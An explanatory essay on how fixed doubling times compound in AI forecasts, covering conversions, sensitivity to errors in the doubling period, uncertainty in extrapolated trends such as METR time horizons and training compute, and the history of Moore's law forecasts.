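# Compounding growth in AI: what a fixed doubling time implies over decades, and how much depends on the doubling period

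## Repeated doubling and what is said to double in AI

Exponential growth is growth by the same multiple in every equal period of time. Savings at a fixed interest rate grow this way, and so does an epidemic in its early weeks. A convenient measure of the speed is the doubling time, the time a quantity takes to become twice as large. Many forecasts about artificial intelligence start from a doubling time. A researcher finds that something in AI, most often the computing power that goes into the largest models, has been doubling every few months, and extends the trend into the future. Within a decade or two, the projected quantity passes a thousand, then a million, then a billion times today's level. Some forecasters then conclude that AI systems will improve by a similar margin.

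### The arithmetic

In its plainest form the argument runs as follows. A quantity doubles every T years. Nothing changes T. After t years, then, the quantity has grown by

growth factor = 2^(t/T)

The exponent t/T is the number of doublings. Ten doublings multiply the starting amount by 1,024, twenty by 1,048,576 and thirty by 1,073,741,824, or roughly a thousand, a million and a billion. With a doubling time of six months, these increases take five, ten and fifteen years.

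Most of the growth from repeated doubling comes at the end. Starting from one unit, successive doublings add 1, 2, 4 and 8 units, and each addition is one unit larger than all the earlier ones combined. After ten of twenty doublings, the quantity is about a tenth of one percent of its final size. People who trust the trend therefore give little weight to how modest current levels look. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress*, a popular essay, compares AI with the first weeks of COVID, when the rate at which cases were doubling was much more informative than the few hundred cases outside China. Late growth also makes the forecast fragile, because if growth stops three doublings early, the total is one eighth of the prediction.

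The projected increase also depends on the starting date. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says in one place that the largest models could use 125 times more computation by 2030, and in another that they could use roughly 3,000 times more. Growth of fivefold a year gives a factor of 125 after three years and 3,125 after five, so two extra years at the same rate would account for the difference.

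Researchers quote the same speed in three different units. With T in months, the conversions are:

yearly multiple = 2^(12/T)

orders of magnitude per year = 3.61/T

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, or about 3.3 doublings. The 3.61 is twelve times the base-ten logarithm of 2, and dividing it by the base-ten logarithm of a yearly multiple gives the doubling time in months. For example, *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, gives a growth rate of fivefold a year for the computation behind leading language models. The logarithm of 5 is 0.70, so this rate is the same as 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months (3.61 divided by 0.70).

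| Doubling time | Yearly multiple | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 10 | 1.00 |
| 5.2 months | 5 | 0.70 |
| 7 months | 3.3 | 0.52 |
| 9 months | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| 12 months | 2 | 0.30 |
| 24 months | 1.4 | 0.15 |

The rule of 72, a shortcut from personal finance, estimates the doubling time in years by dividing 72 by the yearly percentage growth. At 10 percent growth it gives 7.2 years, close to the correct 7.3. At the growth rates common in AI, its estimates are too short. The blog post *Rule of 72* (2026) applies it to growth of 60 percent a year and gets just over a year, but the true figure is nearly eighteen months. For fivefold yearly growth, an increase of 400 percent, the rule gives 2.2 months instead of 5.2.

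Forecasters often multiply two trends together. The yearly multiples then multiply, the orders of magnitude add, and the product's doubling time T is given by 1/T = 1/T₁ + 1/T₂, where T₁ and T₂ are the doubling times of the two trends. If two quantities each double every twelve months, their product doubles every six.

### Computation and training

Computers usually handle numbers with fractional parts in a format called floating point. One addition or multiplication of such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. In *The Exponential Compute Ramp*, Mustafa Suleyman (2026) describes a room full of people with calculators, where each press of the equals key is one FLOP. Suleyman co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and wrote the essay while at Microsoft.

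FLOPS, with a final capital S, measures speed in operations per second, while FLOP measures an amount of work done. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes FLOPS as a flow and FLOP as a stock. A chip that runs at one petaFLOPS, a million billion operations per second, completes 86,400 petaFLOP in a day.

An AI model consists largely of adjustable numbers called weights, and training sets their values. The computer repeatedly feeds the model examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them. Most training has traditionally been pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text. Developers then refine the model in post-training.

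Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train one model. The total for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is nearly an octillion (10^27), according to New York Times figures repeated in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (Parekh, 2026). A single one-petaFLOPS chip would need about 32,000 years to do that much computation. Developers finish pretraining in weeks or months because they run tens or hundreds of thousands of chips at once, as Bengio and colleagues explain.

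### Six quantities under one name

When someone says that "AI" or "compute" is doubling, the claim could concern any of several quantities, and they grow at different speeds.

The oldest of these measures is the number of transistors on a chip, the subject of Moore's law. Transistors are the microscopic switches that do the calculating. Even this count can depend on what is treated as one chip. Nvidia's B200 has 208 billion transistors, but Suleyman notes that they sit on two pieces of silicon joined together.

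Price-performance is the computing power per dollar of hardware. It can improve without anyone spending more, and it doesn't measure how much companies spend.

Training compute can rise even when price-performance doesn't, because a developer can buy more chips or run them for longer. According to Epoch AI, price-performance has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, while training compute has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020. In an older post that follows the field from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, two landmark systems of the 2010s, OpenAI chose training compute as the measure most likely to track how powerful the best models are, ahead of the speed of a single chip or the capacity of the biggest data centre.

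Analysts measure the world's stock of AI chips by its combined computing power. Because chips differ, they convert them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100. In the data behind Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, for example, an estimated 147,645 older A100 chips from early 2022 count as 46,554 H100s. By May 2026 the stock had reached about 20 million H100 equivalents, and the companies that build the leading models used less than half of it, as the title of Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) indicates. The stock could double without any single model receiving more computation.

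The stock of AI computing power is easily confused with the sales that add to it, but their estimated doubling times currently differ. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, a New York Times article, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues write of 20 million AI chips and expect that number to double every nine months. Epoch AI's 20 million are H100 equivalents, not physical chips. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, also reports a nine-month doubling time, but for the computing power sold each quarter. Epoch AI's estimate for the stock since 2022 was seven months. If sales keep doubling every nine months, the stock's growth will slow towards that pace, so the article may turn out roughly right about the coming years.

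Algorithmic efficiency doubles when a developer needs half as much computation to reach the same level of performance. Researchers can't measure this directly, so they infer it by comparing models. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which beats GPT-4.5 on a range of tests even though OpenAI probably trained it with less computation. Forecasters usually use "effective compute" to mean physical computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year.

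Capability, meaning which tasks a system can perform and how well, has no natural unit. Researchers estimate it with benchmarks, which are standard tests with a fixed set of tasks and a score. A percentage score cannot keep doubling, because a model that already answers 60 percent of the questions correctly would have to score above 100 percent.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its dashboard reports growth in training compute, chip sales and price-performance as multiples per year, with doubling times, but reports growth in the ECI only in points. The ECI has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through intermediate steps before they answer) came out. Differences on this scale are meaningful but ratios are not, much as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. The time horizon,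 the length of task that an AI system can complete, is a measure of capability that can double, which probably explains some of its popularity in arguments about repeated doubling.

Pretraining loss is an intermediate measure between computation and capability. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post that calls this measure log-perplexity, gives values for the company's own models, measured on its internal code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The loss fell by less than a quarter as the models went from fluent conversation to new mathematics, and nothing in the series doubled.

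### The argument as people make it

*Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* states that something that doubles twice a year will grow by a factor of a million in a decade. This is correct for 20 doublings, but the example given is the length of tasks that AI can complete, which the essay says at the start doubles every seven months. At that rate, a decade holds about 17 doublings, and task length grows by a factor of roughly 145,000, about a seventh of a million.

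The essay also cites 25-fold annual growth in the number of AI models that people can run, and more than threefold annual growth in both compute and algorithmic efficiency. It uses all of these to support a single forecast of explosive economic growth. Its conclusion is more cautious than its arithmetic, since it grants that progress might level off and argues mainly against being confident that it will.

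Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, made a looser version of the claim in a podcast interview that *Rule of 72* quotes. He spoke of gains of five to ten times every year, and of 100,000 to a million times over ten years, from hardware alone. These figures are inconsistent, because fivefold annual growth comes to nearly ten million times over ten years and tenfold growth to ten billion, while a gain of 100,000 to a million times needs only three- to fourfold growth a year.

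Suleyman makes the fullest case, arguing that training compute for the leading models has grown a trillion-fold since 2010 and that everything else in AI follows from that growth. The essay forecasts another thousandfold increase in "effective compute" by the end of 2028. It defines effective compute as the number of calculations a computer can actually run during a training job, which includes only physical computation. At Epoch AI's fivefold annual rate, physical computation would grow about 80 times between April 2026 and the end of 2028. Algorithmic efficiency, which Suleyman reports is doubling every eight months, would add a factor of about 17, bringing the total increase to about 1,400 times. The forecast is therefore reasonable for effective compute in the usual sense, which includes algorithmic efficiency, but about twelve times too high under the essay's own definition, unless growth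 in training compute speeds up.

According to *WHERE’S THE OFF SWITCH?*, a post on the political blog Instapundit, a nine-month doubling in the performance of AI supercomputers makes computers 10,000 times faster in ten years and a million times faster in fifteen. The arithmetic is right, but the post then goes straight from faster computers to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, and offers no measurement that connects them.

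### Three premises

Nobody disputes that 2^20 is about a million. What the evidence has to support is everything that goes into the formula and everything that people take out of it:

1. T has been measured correctly.
2. T will stay fixed for as long as the forecast runs.
3. The thing that doubles is the thing we care about.

Measuring T is hard even for training compute, which can at least be counted. Suleyman's figure of trillion-fold growth over fifteen years implies a doubling every 4.5 months. Parekh's figures for OpenAI's GPT models, a fifty-million-fold rise in eight years, imply 3.8 months. Epoch AI finds 5.2 months. These estimates may all be correct, because they cover different periods and different models. Epoch AI fits a trend to the five largest language models at any given time, while the GPT figure compares the first and latest models in one company's line. A forecaster still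 has to choose one value for T, which appears in the exponent of the growth formula.

Whether T stays fixed depends on factories, power stations, budgets and ideas, so past data can't settle it. Some of these series have already changed speed. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so its doubling time rose from under five months to about nine. By contrast, the trend in pretraining loss at OpenAI accelerated steeply in 2026. A constant T is a useful default assumption when nothing better is available, but the actual doubling time can shorten or lengthen.

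Popular accounts pay the least attention to how growth in the doubling quantity translates into the outcomes we care about, and this is probably where most of the disagreement lies. OpenAI regards pretraining loss as the best single guide to progress, but concedes that it "does not directly correspond to a task we care about". It argues for tracking the loss because past improvements brought entirely new abilities. That pattern is real, but it doesn't tell us how much ability a given improvement in loss will add.

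Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, write that the amount of computation does not alone determine what a system can do. They also separate three events that forecasts tend to merge: when a capability first exists, when companies build it into widely used products, and when it begins to change productivity, jobs or security on a large scale. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first installations. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI will take as long, since software spreads almost instantly and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Even so, a researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

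## How a small change in the doubling time changes the result

Quoted doubling times for AI and its hardware range from about four months to about two years. Over ten years, doubling every four months multiplies a quantity by about a billion, while doubling every two years multiplies it by 32.

| Doubling time | Growth after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.1 billion | 1.2 × 10^18 | 1.2 × 10^27 |
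| 6 months | 1.0 million | 1.1 trillion | 1.2 × 10^18 |
| 7 months | 145,000 | 21 billion | 3.0 × 10^15 |
| 12 months | 1,024 | 1.0 million | 1.1 billion |
| 18 months | 102 | 10,300 | 1.0 million |
| 24 months | 32 | 1,024 | 32,768 |

Over twenty years, a doubling time of 24 months gives growth of about a thousand times, 18 months about ten thousand, 12 months about a million and 6 months about a trillion. Halving the doubling time squares the result because it doubles the number of doublings, so going from 24 months to 12 raises growth from about a thousand times to about a million. Going from 24 months to 18 adds only a third more doublings, from 10 to 13.3, but multiplies the result by about ten.

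Shortening the doubling time from 7 months to 6 makes the result 7 times larger after ten years, 52 times larger after twenty and 380 times larger after thirty.

### What a 10 percent error does

The general rule comes from taking the natural logarithm of the growth factor F:

ln F = t ln 2 / T

Differentiating with respect to T gives, for small errors,

percentage change in F ≈ −ln F × percentage change in T

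The natural logarithm of a thousand is 6.9, of a million 13.8 and of a billion 20.7. Therefore, if T turns out 1 percent longer than expected, a thousandfold forecast is about 7 percent too high and a billion-fold forecast about 20 percent too high. Because ln F is proportional to t, the same error in T makes the forecast more inaccurate the further ahead it reaches.

For larger errors the approximation breaks down, and the exact relation is

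new F = F^(old T / new T)

If a forecast predicts billion-fold growth, making the doubling time T 10 percent longer lowers the exponent of ten from 9 to 9/1.1, or 8.18. The growth factor is then about 152 million, 6.6 times smaller. Making T 10 percent shorter raises the exponent to 10 and the growth factor to ten billion. Epoch AI gives a doubling time of 5.2 months for training compute. At that rate, a billion-fold increase takes thirteen years, and 10 percent of T is about sixteen days.

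Few estimates of T are accurate to 10 percent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation METR, put the doubling time of AI's time horizon at 207 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Although this estimate is fairly tight, over ten years the interval corresponds to anything from a 38,000-fold to a 4.2-million-fold increase.

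Other intervals are much wider. *Think Fast* (2026) measures the time horizon of models that have to answer without writing out their reasoning first. Adding longer tasks with many steps gives a doubling time of 319 days, with an interval of 155 to 612 days. Ten years of growth could therefore mean anything from a factor of 63 to a factor of 12 million. The paper describes the exponential trend as robust, and it may well be, but T is too uncertain to predict the level in ten years with much precision.

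### "How much?" and "when?"

The picture changes if the forecaster asks when a quantity will reach a certain level. Solving the growth formula for time gives

t = T × log₂ F

The time needed to reach a given target is proportional to the doubling time T, whereas T appears in the exponent when calculating growth over a fixed period. A 10 percent error in T therefore changes the waiting time by 10 percent, whatever the target.

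People have proposed doubling times of both 4 and 7 months for the time horizon. Over ten years, these give growth factors of about 1.1 billion and 145,000, which differ by a factor of more than 7,000. The gap is much smaller for the time AI systems need to get from one-hour tasks to one-month tasks, where a month means 167 working hours. That increase requires 7.4 doublings, which take about 30 months with the shorter doubling time and 52 months with the longer one, a difference of less than two years.

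Projected dates are also not very sensitive to the starting point. If today's level is ten times lower than measured, reaching a given level takes another 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at the faster pace and 23 at the slower one. This is why Kwa and colleagues could accept large errors in the absolute length of tasks and still extrapolate to a date. Their central estimate for one-month tasks was mid-2029, with an 80 percent interval about two years wide.

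The advantage shrinks for distant targets. A billion-fold increase takes 10 years at 4 months per doubling and 17.5 years at 7 months, a difference large enough to seriously affect plans. The advantage also depends on the doubling time, T, staying fixed. In a January note on the limits of its measurements, METR (2026) points to one forecasting model in which different assumptions about how the doubling time changes can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

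A researcher who cares about a threshold, such as the first AI system that can do a month of software work, can ask when it will be reached. An electricity company deciding how much capacity to build by 2035 has to forecast an amount, which is harder because the doubling time is in the exponent, so a small error in it can cause a large error in the forecast.

### Averaging over an uncertain doubling time

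Suppose a forecaster thinks that T is equally likely to be 4 or 7 months and wants one number for growth over ten years. There are at least three plausible ways to find the middle:

- Averaging the two doubling times gives 5.5 months and growth of 3.7 million times.
- Averaging the numbers of doublings, 30 and 17.1, gives growth of 12.5 million times.
- Averaging the two growth factors gives 537 million.

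The last figure is simply half of the faster scenario. It would hardly change if the slower scenario involved no growth at all.

The same thing happens when T can take a whole range of values. Let the number of doublings follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The growth factor, 2 raised to that number, then follows a lognormal distribution, which is the name for any quantity whose logarithm is normal. It has a long tail on the high side. An outcome five doublings above expectations multiplies the result by 32, while an outcome five doublings below only takes away 97 percent of it. The high outcomes pull the mean far above the median, the value that the result has an even chance of exceeding. If s is the standard deviation of the number of doublings, then

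mean / median = exp(s² (ln 2)² / 2)

If the number of doublings follows a bell curve with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5, the median growth factor is 2^20, or about a million. The mean growth factor is about 425 million, or 406 times the median. Growth has only about a 4 percent chance of reaching that mean, because it would take nearly 29 doublings. Half of the mean comes from outcomes with more than 37 doublings, which have a combined probability of about one in 3,800. Nobody knows the probability of such extreme outcomes accurately, and a bell curve chosen for convenience is a poor guide to it.

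A standard deviation of 5 doublings is large for a forecast of 20. The interval Kwa and colleagues report corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 10 percent, or 2 doublings in 20, which makes the mean only 2.6 times the median. But the standard deviation grows with the length of the forecast, and the ratio of mean to median grows exponentially with the square of the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 10 doublings, the mean is 27 billion times the median.

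If the doubling time T is itself normally distributed, the mean growth factor is infinite, because a normal distribution gives some probability to doubling times arbitrarily close to zero. The median growth factor is still an ordinary finite number.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that a forecaster can choose the best single number to report only after learning the scoring rule, which sets the penalty for being wrong. The best choice is the mean if the penalty is the squared error, and the median if it is the absolute error. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023), which deals with similarly lopsided forecasts, warns that scoring a forecaster's mean by absolute error is incoherent, since the forecaster would have reported the median under that rule.

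For long-range growth, it is usually better to report the median, with a range around it, than the mean. The median has a plain meaning and doesn't depend on the far tail. The median and range can also be converted directly from logarithms to the original units. Carnegie Mellon University's *Predictive Inference for the Simple Linear Model* (2015), a set of lecture notes, explains that a prediction interval keeps the same probability when its ends are converted this way. The mean can't be converted directly, because converting the mean of the logarithms doesn't give the mean of the original quantity. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, forecast median costs for this reason, and add that the median requires no estimate of the variance.

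The mean is useful when a cost or benefit rises in direct proportion to the quantity. For example, a company that pays a fixed price per unit of computation needs the mean amount to calculate its expected bill. The consequences of AI probably don't scale that way. A forecaster who uses the mean should say so, because the figure will otherwise look like a prediction of what is likely to happen.

The range is best stated as a ratio. *Analyzing lognormal data*, a guide for biologists, recommends ratios over differences for data of this kind. In the example with 20 expected doublings, the 95 percent range runs from about 1,200 to about 930 million times, or about a million multiplied or divided by 900. The assumptions imply this range, uncomfortable as it is to publish. Similarly, Sarma and colleagues urge decision-makers to use forecasts to structure scenarios, and call for open tests of how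 much the results depend on the assumptions.

### Fitting a line to the logarithms

Exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and researchers estimate T from the slope of that line. They take the logarithm of each measurement, plot it against the date and fit the line by least squares, which means choosing the line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances to the points. With logarithms to base 2, the slope b is the number of doublings per year, and T is 12/b months. If x is a date, y the logarithm of the measurement, and x̄ and ȳ their averages, the slope is

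b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

Each measurement influences the slope in proportion to its distance from the average date. The oldest and newest measurements therefore affect the slope most, and those in the middle hardly affect it.

The uncertainty in the slope depends on the scatter of the points around the line, which statisticians call s, and on how widely the dates spread:

standard error of b = s / √Σ(x − x̄)²

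A short window makes the estimate less precise because it contains fewer points and they lie closer together. If models come out at a steady rate, halving the window nearly triples the standard error.

In an invented example, thirteen models are released at six-month intervals over six years, and their scores double every 7 months. If the newest model's score is doubled and the others stay the same, the fitted doubling time falls only slightly, to 6.7 months. But if the researcher uses only the five models from the last two years, the same change lowers the doubling time to 5.7 months and makes the projected growth over the following ten years sixteen times larger.

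The newest measurements in the time-horizon data are the least certain. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, could complete tasks that take people 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, so few tasks were left that could set an upper limit. In a March review of its methods, METR (2026) found that leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the estimate from about 12 hours to about 7. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a warning since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

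*How to game the METR plot* objects that people were drawing large conclusions about AI progress from just 14 task samples. The objection is fair for comparisons between individual models, but it has less force against the long-run slope, because many errors affect all models together. If the tasks of a certain length happen to be easy, every model looks better, and the line moves up without becoming much steeper. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues trust their slope more than any single point on the line.

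METR's January note adds that it makes little difference whether GPT-2, a 2019 model, had a time horizon of half a second or three seconds, since the slope is similar either way. That is true for dating a nearby milestone. But in the thirteen-model example, a change of this size in the oldest point would alter the slope by about 10 percent and the ten-year growth factor about threefold.

### Choosing where to start

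The start date of the data used to estimate the doubling time can matter more than anything else in the calculation. When METR (2026) updated its set of tasks, it estimated a doubling time of about 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Over ten years, these doubling times imply growth by factors of about 400,000, 250 million and 2 trillion. The choice of tasks also affected the estimates, as the older set gave doubling times of 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024.

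Projections of training compute are also sensitive to the doubling time. OpenAI estimated a doubling time of 3.4 months for 2012 to 2018. Ten years of growth at that rate gives a result nearly 5,000 times larger than ten years at Epoch AI's estimate of 5.2 months.

There is no rule for choosing the right window. If growth has sped up, a window that starts in 2019 underestimates the current pace because it includes the slower period, but if growth hasn't sped up, a window that starts in 2024 mostly measures noise. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their estimate for 2024 and 2025 because it was based on only seven models. The usual confidence intervals also don't account for a forecaster picking the start date after looking at the chart.

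A forecast can be nearly right even if its data ends at an unlucky date. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into a single capability score, checks how a forecast would have done using only data up to September 2024. The cutoff is meant to be as harsh as possible, since reasoning models arrived just then. The forecast would have been slightly too low.

A constant doubling time is itself an assumption. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits time horizons with S-shaped curves instead and predicts a plateau in the near future. The S-shaped model matches the existing data more closely than METR's exponential, but by the paper's own account it has more adjustable parameters and the comparison isn't rigorous. METR objects that the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data produce very different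 ceilings. This is a good reason to distrust the predicted plateau, and equally a reason not to treat a close exponential fit as evidence that no ceiling exists. A reanalysis that arrives at a doubling time of 4.3 months makes the broader point in its title, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*.

The scale used to measure progress can also affect the apparent doubling time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) compares how long tasks take people with how hard they are for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A generation of models that crossed the easier range would appear to have a shorter doubling time, even if it hadn't improved any faster.

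### The error of an extrapolated line

Extending a fitted line into the future adds the uncertainty of the slope to the ordinary scatter of the points. For n points and a forecast date x₀, the standard error of the prediction is

s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(x − x̄)²)

The 1 under the square root represents the scatter of the new measurement, 1/n represents the uncertainty in the line's height, and the remaining term represents the uncertainty in its slope. Multiplying the standard error by a number from the t-distribution gives a prediction interval. That number is larger when there are few points.

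Penn State's *SLR Estimation & Prediction*, a statistics course, uses data on skin cancer deaths and latitude in 49 American states to show how confidence intervals widen away from the middle of the data. At 40 degrees north, near the middle, the 95 percent interval for the average death rate spans 11 deaths per 10 million people. At 28 degrees, it spans almost 30. When a fitted growth trend is extended to dates far from the data, most of the error comes from uncertainty in the slope. The error in the number of doublings then grows in proportion to the distance from the data, and the error in the growth factor grows exponentially.

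The next table applies the formula to all thirteen models in the invented example, which typically scatter around the line by a factor of two, and to the five most recent alone. Each entry is the factor by which the true value could be above or below the forecast, at 95 percent confidence.

| Years beyond the last model | Thirteen models over six years | Five models over two years |
|---|---|---|
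| 1 | 6 | 40 |
| 5 | 11 | 6,100 |
| 10 | 28 | 5.6 million |
| 20 | 230 | 6 trillion |

Six years of data are enough for a rough forecast of the next five or ten years, but two years of data give almost no basis for forecasting beyond the next year or two, even if the trend looks straight on a chart.

These intervals are still too narrow. According to the Penn State course, the formula is valid only for values within the range of the data, and every forecast falls outside that range. The formula also treats deviations from the line as independent, so that a bad year has no effect on the next one. In practice, a delayed factory or an unexpected breakthrough can shift all later values.

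Farmer and Lafond built their forecasts around this difference. In their model the logarithm of a technology's cost follows a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by an average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate instead of fading away. A forecaster who estimates the average change from the last m years and looks τ years ahead should expect a squared error, measured in units of the yearly variance, of

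(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from future shocks and would remain even if the forecaster knew the average rate exactly. The τ²/m term comes from not knowing that rate. With five years of history, the typical error is about 1.5 times the size of a normal yearly shock after one year, 7.7 times after ten years and 14 times after twenty. If the forecaster knew the rate exactly, the ten-year figure would fall to 3.2.

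To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond forecast the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, as of various past dates, using only the data available at the time. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the theory predicted, once they had allowed for good and bad years tending to come in runs. They concluded that trends do break, but not so sharply or so often that forecasting is hopeless. For solar panels, whose price had fallen by about 10 percent a year since 1980, they estimated a roughly 5 percent chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013. A probability like this is more useful than a single projected price, and AI forecasters could present their forecasts the same way.

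Basing forecasts on a better explanation of progress than the passage of time may not make them much more accurate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production, on the theory that manufacturers learn by doing. The production-based forecasts were only slightly more accurate, and the two methods made errors that were mostly similar in direction and size.

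Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster also improved less steadily. The logarithm of the cost of American milk fell by about 0.02 a year, with a standard deviation of 0.02. For DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the set, the figures were 0.84 and 0.83. Training compute has been growing fivefold a year, or 1.6 on the same scale, nearly twice as fast as sequencing costs fell. If the pattern extends that far, AI trends will also vary widely from year to year, adding uncertainty to forecasts that are already very sensitive to small errors in T.

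## What earlier doubling forecasts predicted and what happened

Forecasters have been extending growth trends in computing since the 1960s, and many of their target dates have passed. The early forecasts covered only hardware. From the 1970s, some forecasters also used hardware trends to predict when machine intelligence would arrive.

### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, research director of the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, plotted the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component. His handful of data points, going back to 1959, showed this number doubling every year. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), he extended the line for ten more years, from about 60 components to 65,000, roughly a thousandfold increase. He called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain", according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's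 *Moore's Law proposed*, but saw no reason for it to change much within a decade.

Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every 12 months, for a total of ten doublings by 1975. He was nearly right. There were nine doublings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips*, so the doubling time was about 13 months and chips had about half as many components as he had predicted.

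In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) revised his forecast after working out where the growth had come from. He split the 65,000-fold increase from a single transistor in 1959 into three factors. Larger chips contributed a factor of about 20 and finer lines a factor of 32. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what Moore called cleverness, mainly using chip area that earlier designs had wasted. These factors equal 4.3, 5 and 6.6 doublings, for a total of about 16 in 16 years.

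The newest memory chips had hardly any wasted area left, so Moore expected at most another factor of four from clever design. The other two sources of growth had produced 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 21 months. Moore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to about two, which lowers growth over a decade from 1,024-fold to 32-fold.

Moore was wrong about when growth would slow. In *Moore's Law at 40* (2006), he recalls allowing five more years of yearly doubling because Intel was developing a new kind of memory chip that packed components very tightly. But radiation from the chip's packaging erased stored data, Intel dropped the line after one product, and growth slowed immediately. The five extra years would have made a forecast for 1985 nearly six times too high.

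The two-year doubling time has held up well over the long run. Nine doublings from Moore's 1965 chip give about 32,000 components in 1975. Each of the two pieces of silicon in Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, has about 104 billion transistors. The increase from 1975 to 2024 is 21.6 doublings in 49 years, or one every 27 months. Doubling every 24 months would have put about seven times as many transistors on each piece.

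The forecast also influenced the industry. Moore says chip makers noticed that they were introducing a new generation of technology every three years, wrote that pace into a shared roadmap, and then moved to two years to get ahead of their competitors. A trend that companies treat as a target may last longer than one nobody is trying to maintain. Mollick (2006) questions the law's reputation as a reliable guide for business, pointing out that Moore had to change the doubling time after only ten years.

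Other extrapolations from the same period did much worse. In 1975, Moore said that wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips, were growing about as fast as the chips and would keep growing. A colleague later worked out that this implied a 57-inch wafer by 2000. The industry was using 12-inch wafers when Moore told the story. Scepticism could be just as misleading. At a conference in 1964, one executive predicted 250,000 logic gates on a single wafer, when Moore's team was struggling to make a handful. Moore thought the prediction ridiculous, but the industry achieved it.

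### Where the 18 months came from

Many writers give Moore's law a doubling time of 18 months, which means growth of about 100 times in a decade, instead of the 32 times that a two-year doubling time gives. Moore said in a Scientific American interview, *Gordon E. Moore*, that he never used the 18-month figure. It comes from David House, another Intel executive. According to the archived encyclopedia article *Moore's law*, House reasoned in 1975 that if the number of transistors doubled every two years, chip performance would double about every 18 months, because transistors were also getting faster. Doubling rates add, so transistor speed would have to double every 72 months, or six years (1/18 = 1/24 + 1/72).

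People soon mixed up the two quantities. An article in eWeek presents House's 18 months as a claim about the number of transistors. In its 2018 post on training compute, OpenAI originally gave Moore's law an 18-month doubling time, which would have meant 12-fold growth since 2012. AI Impacts preserves that wording. OpenAI later changed the figures to a two-year doubling time and sevenfold growth.

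House's estimate depended on a property of transistors known as Dennard scaling. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described what happens when engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by the same factor k. The transistor can switch k times faster. Its power consumption is proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × switching frequency

When a transistor's dimensions shrink by a factor of k, its capacitance falls by k, its voltage squared falls by k², and its frequency rises by k, so it uses 1/k² as much power. The same area holds k² times as many transistors, so power per unit of area stays constant. Manufacturers could fit more transistors on a chip and run them faster without producing more heat.

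Around 2005, engineers could no longer reduce the voltage much as they shrank transistors, because at very low voltages transistors leak current even when they are switched off. If the voltage stays the same while everything else scales as before, each transistor uses as much power as its larger predecessor, and twice as many transistors produce twice the heat. Manufacturers therefore kept adding transistors but largely stopped raising the clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second. Intel sold a 3.8-gigahertz processor in 2004, and the fastest desktop processors twenty years later ran at about 6 gigahertz. Over that period, the number of transistors on the largest chips doubled about nine times, while clock speed did not double once.

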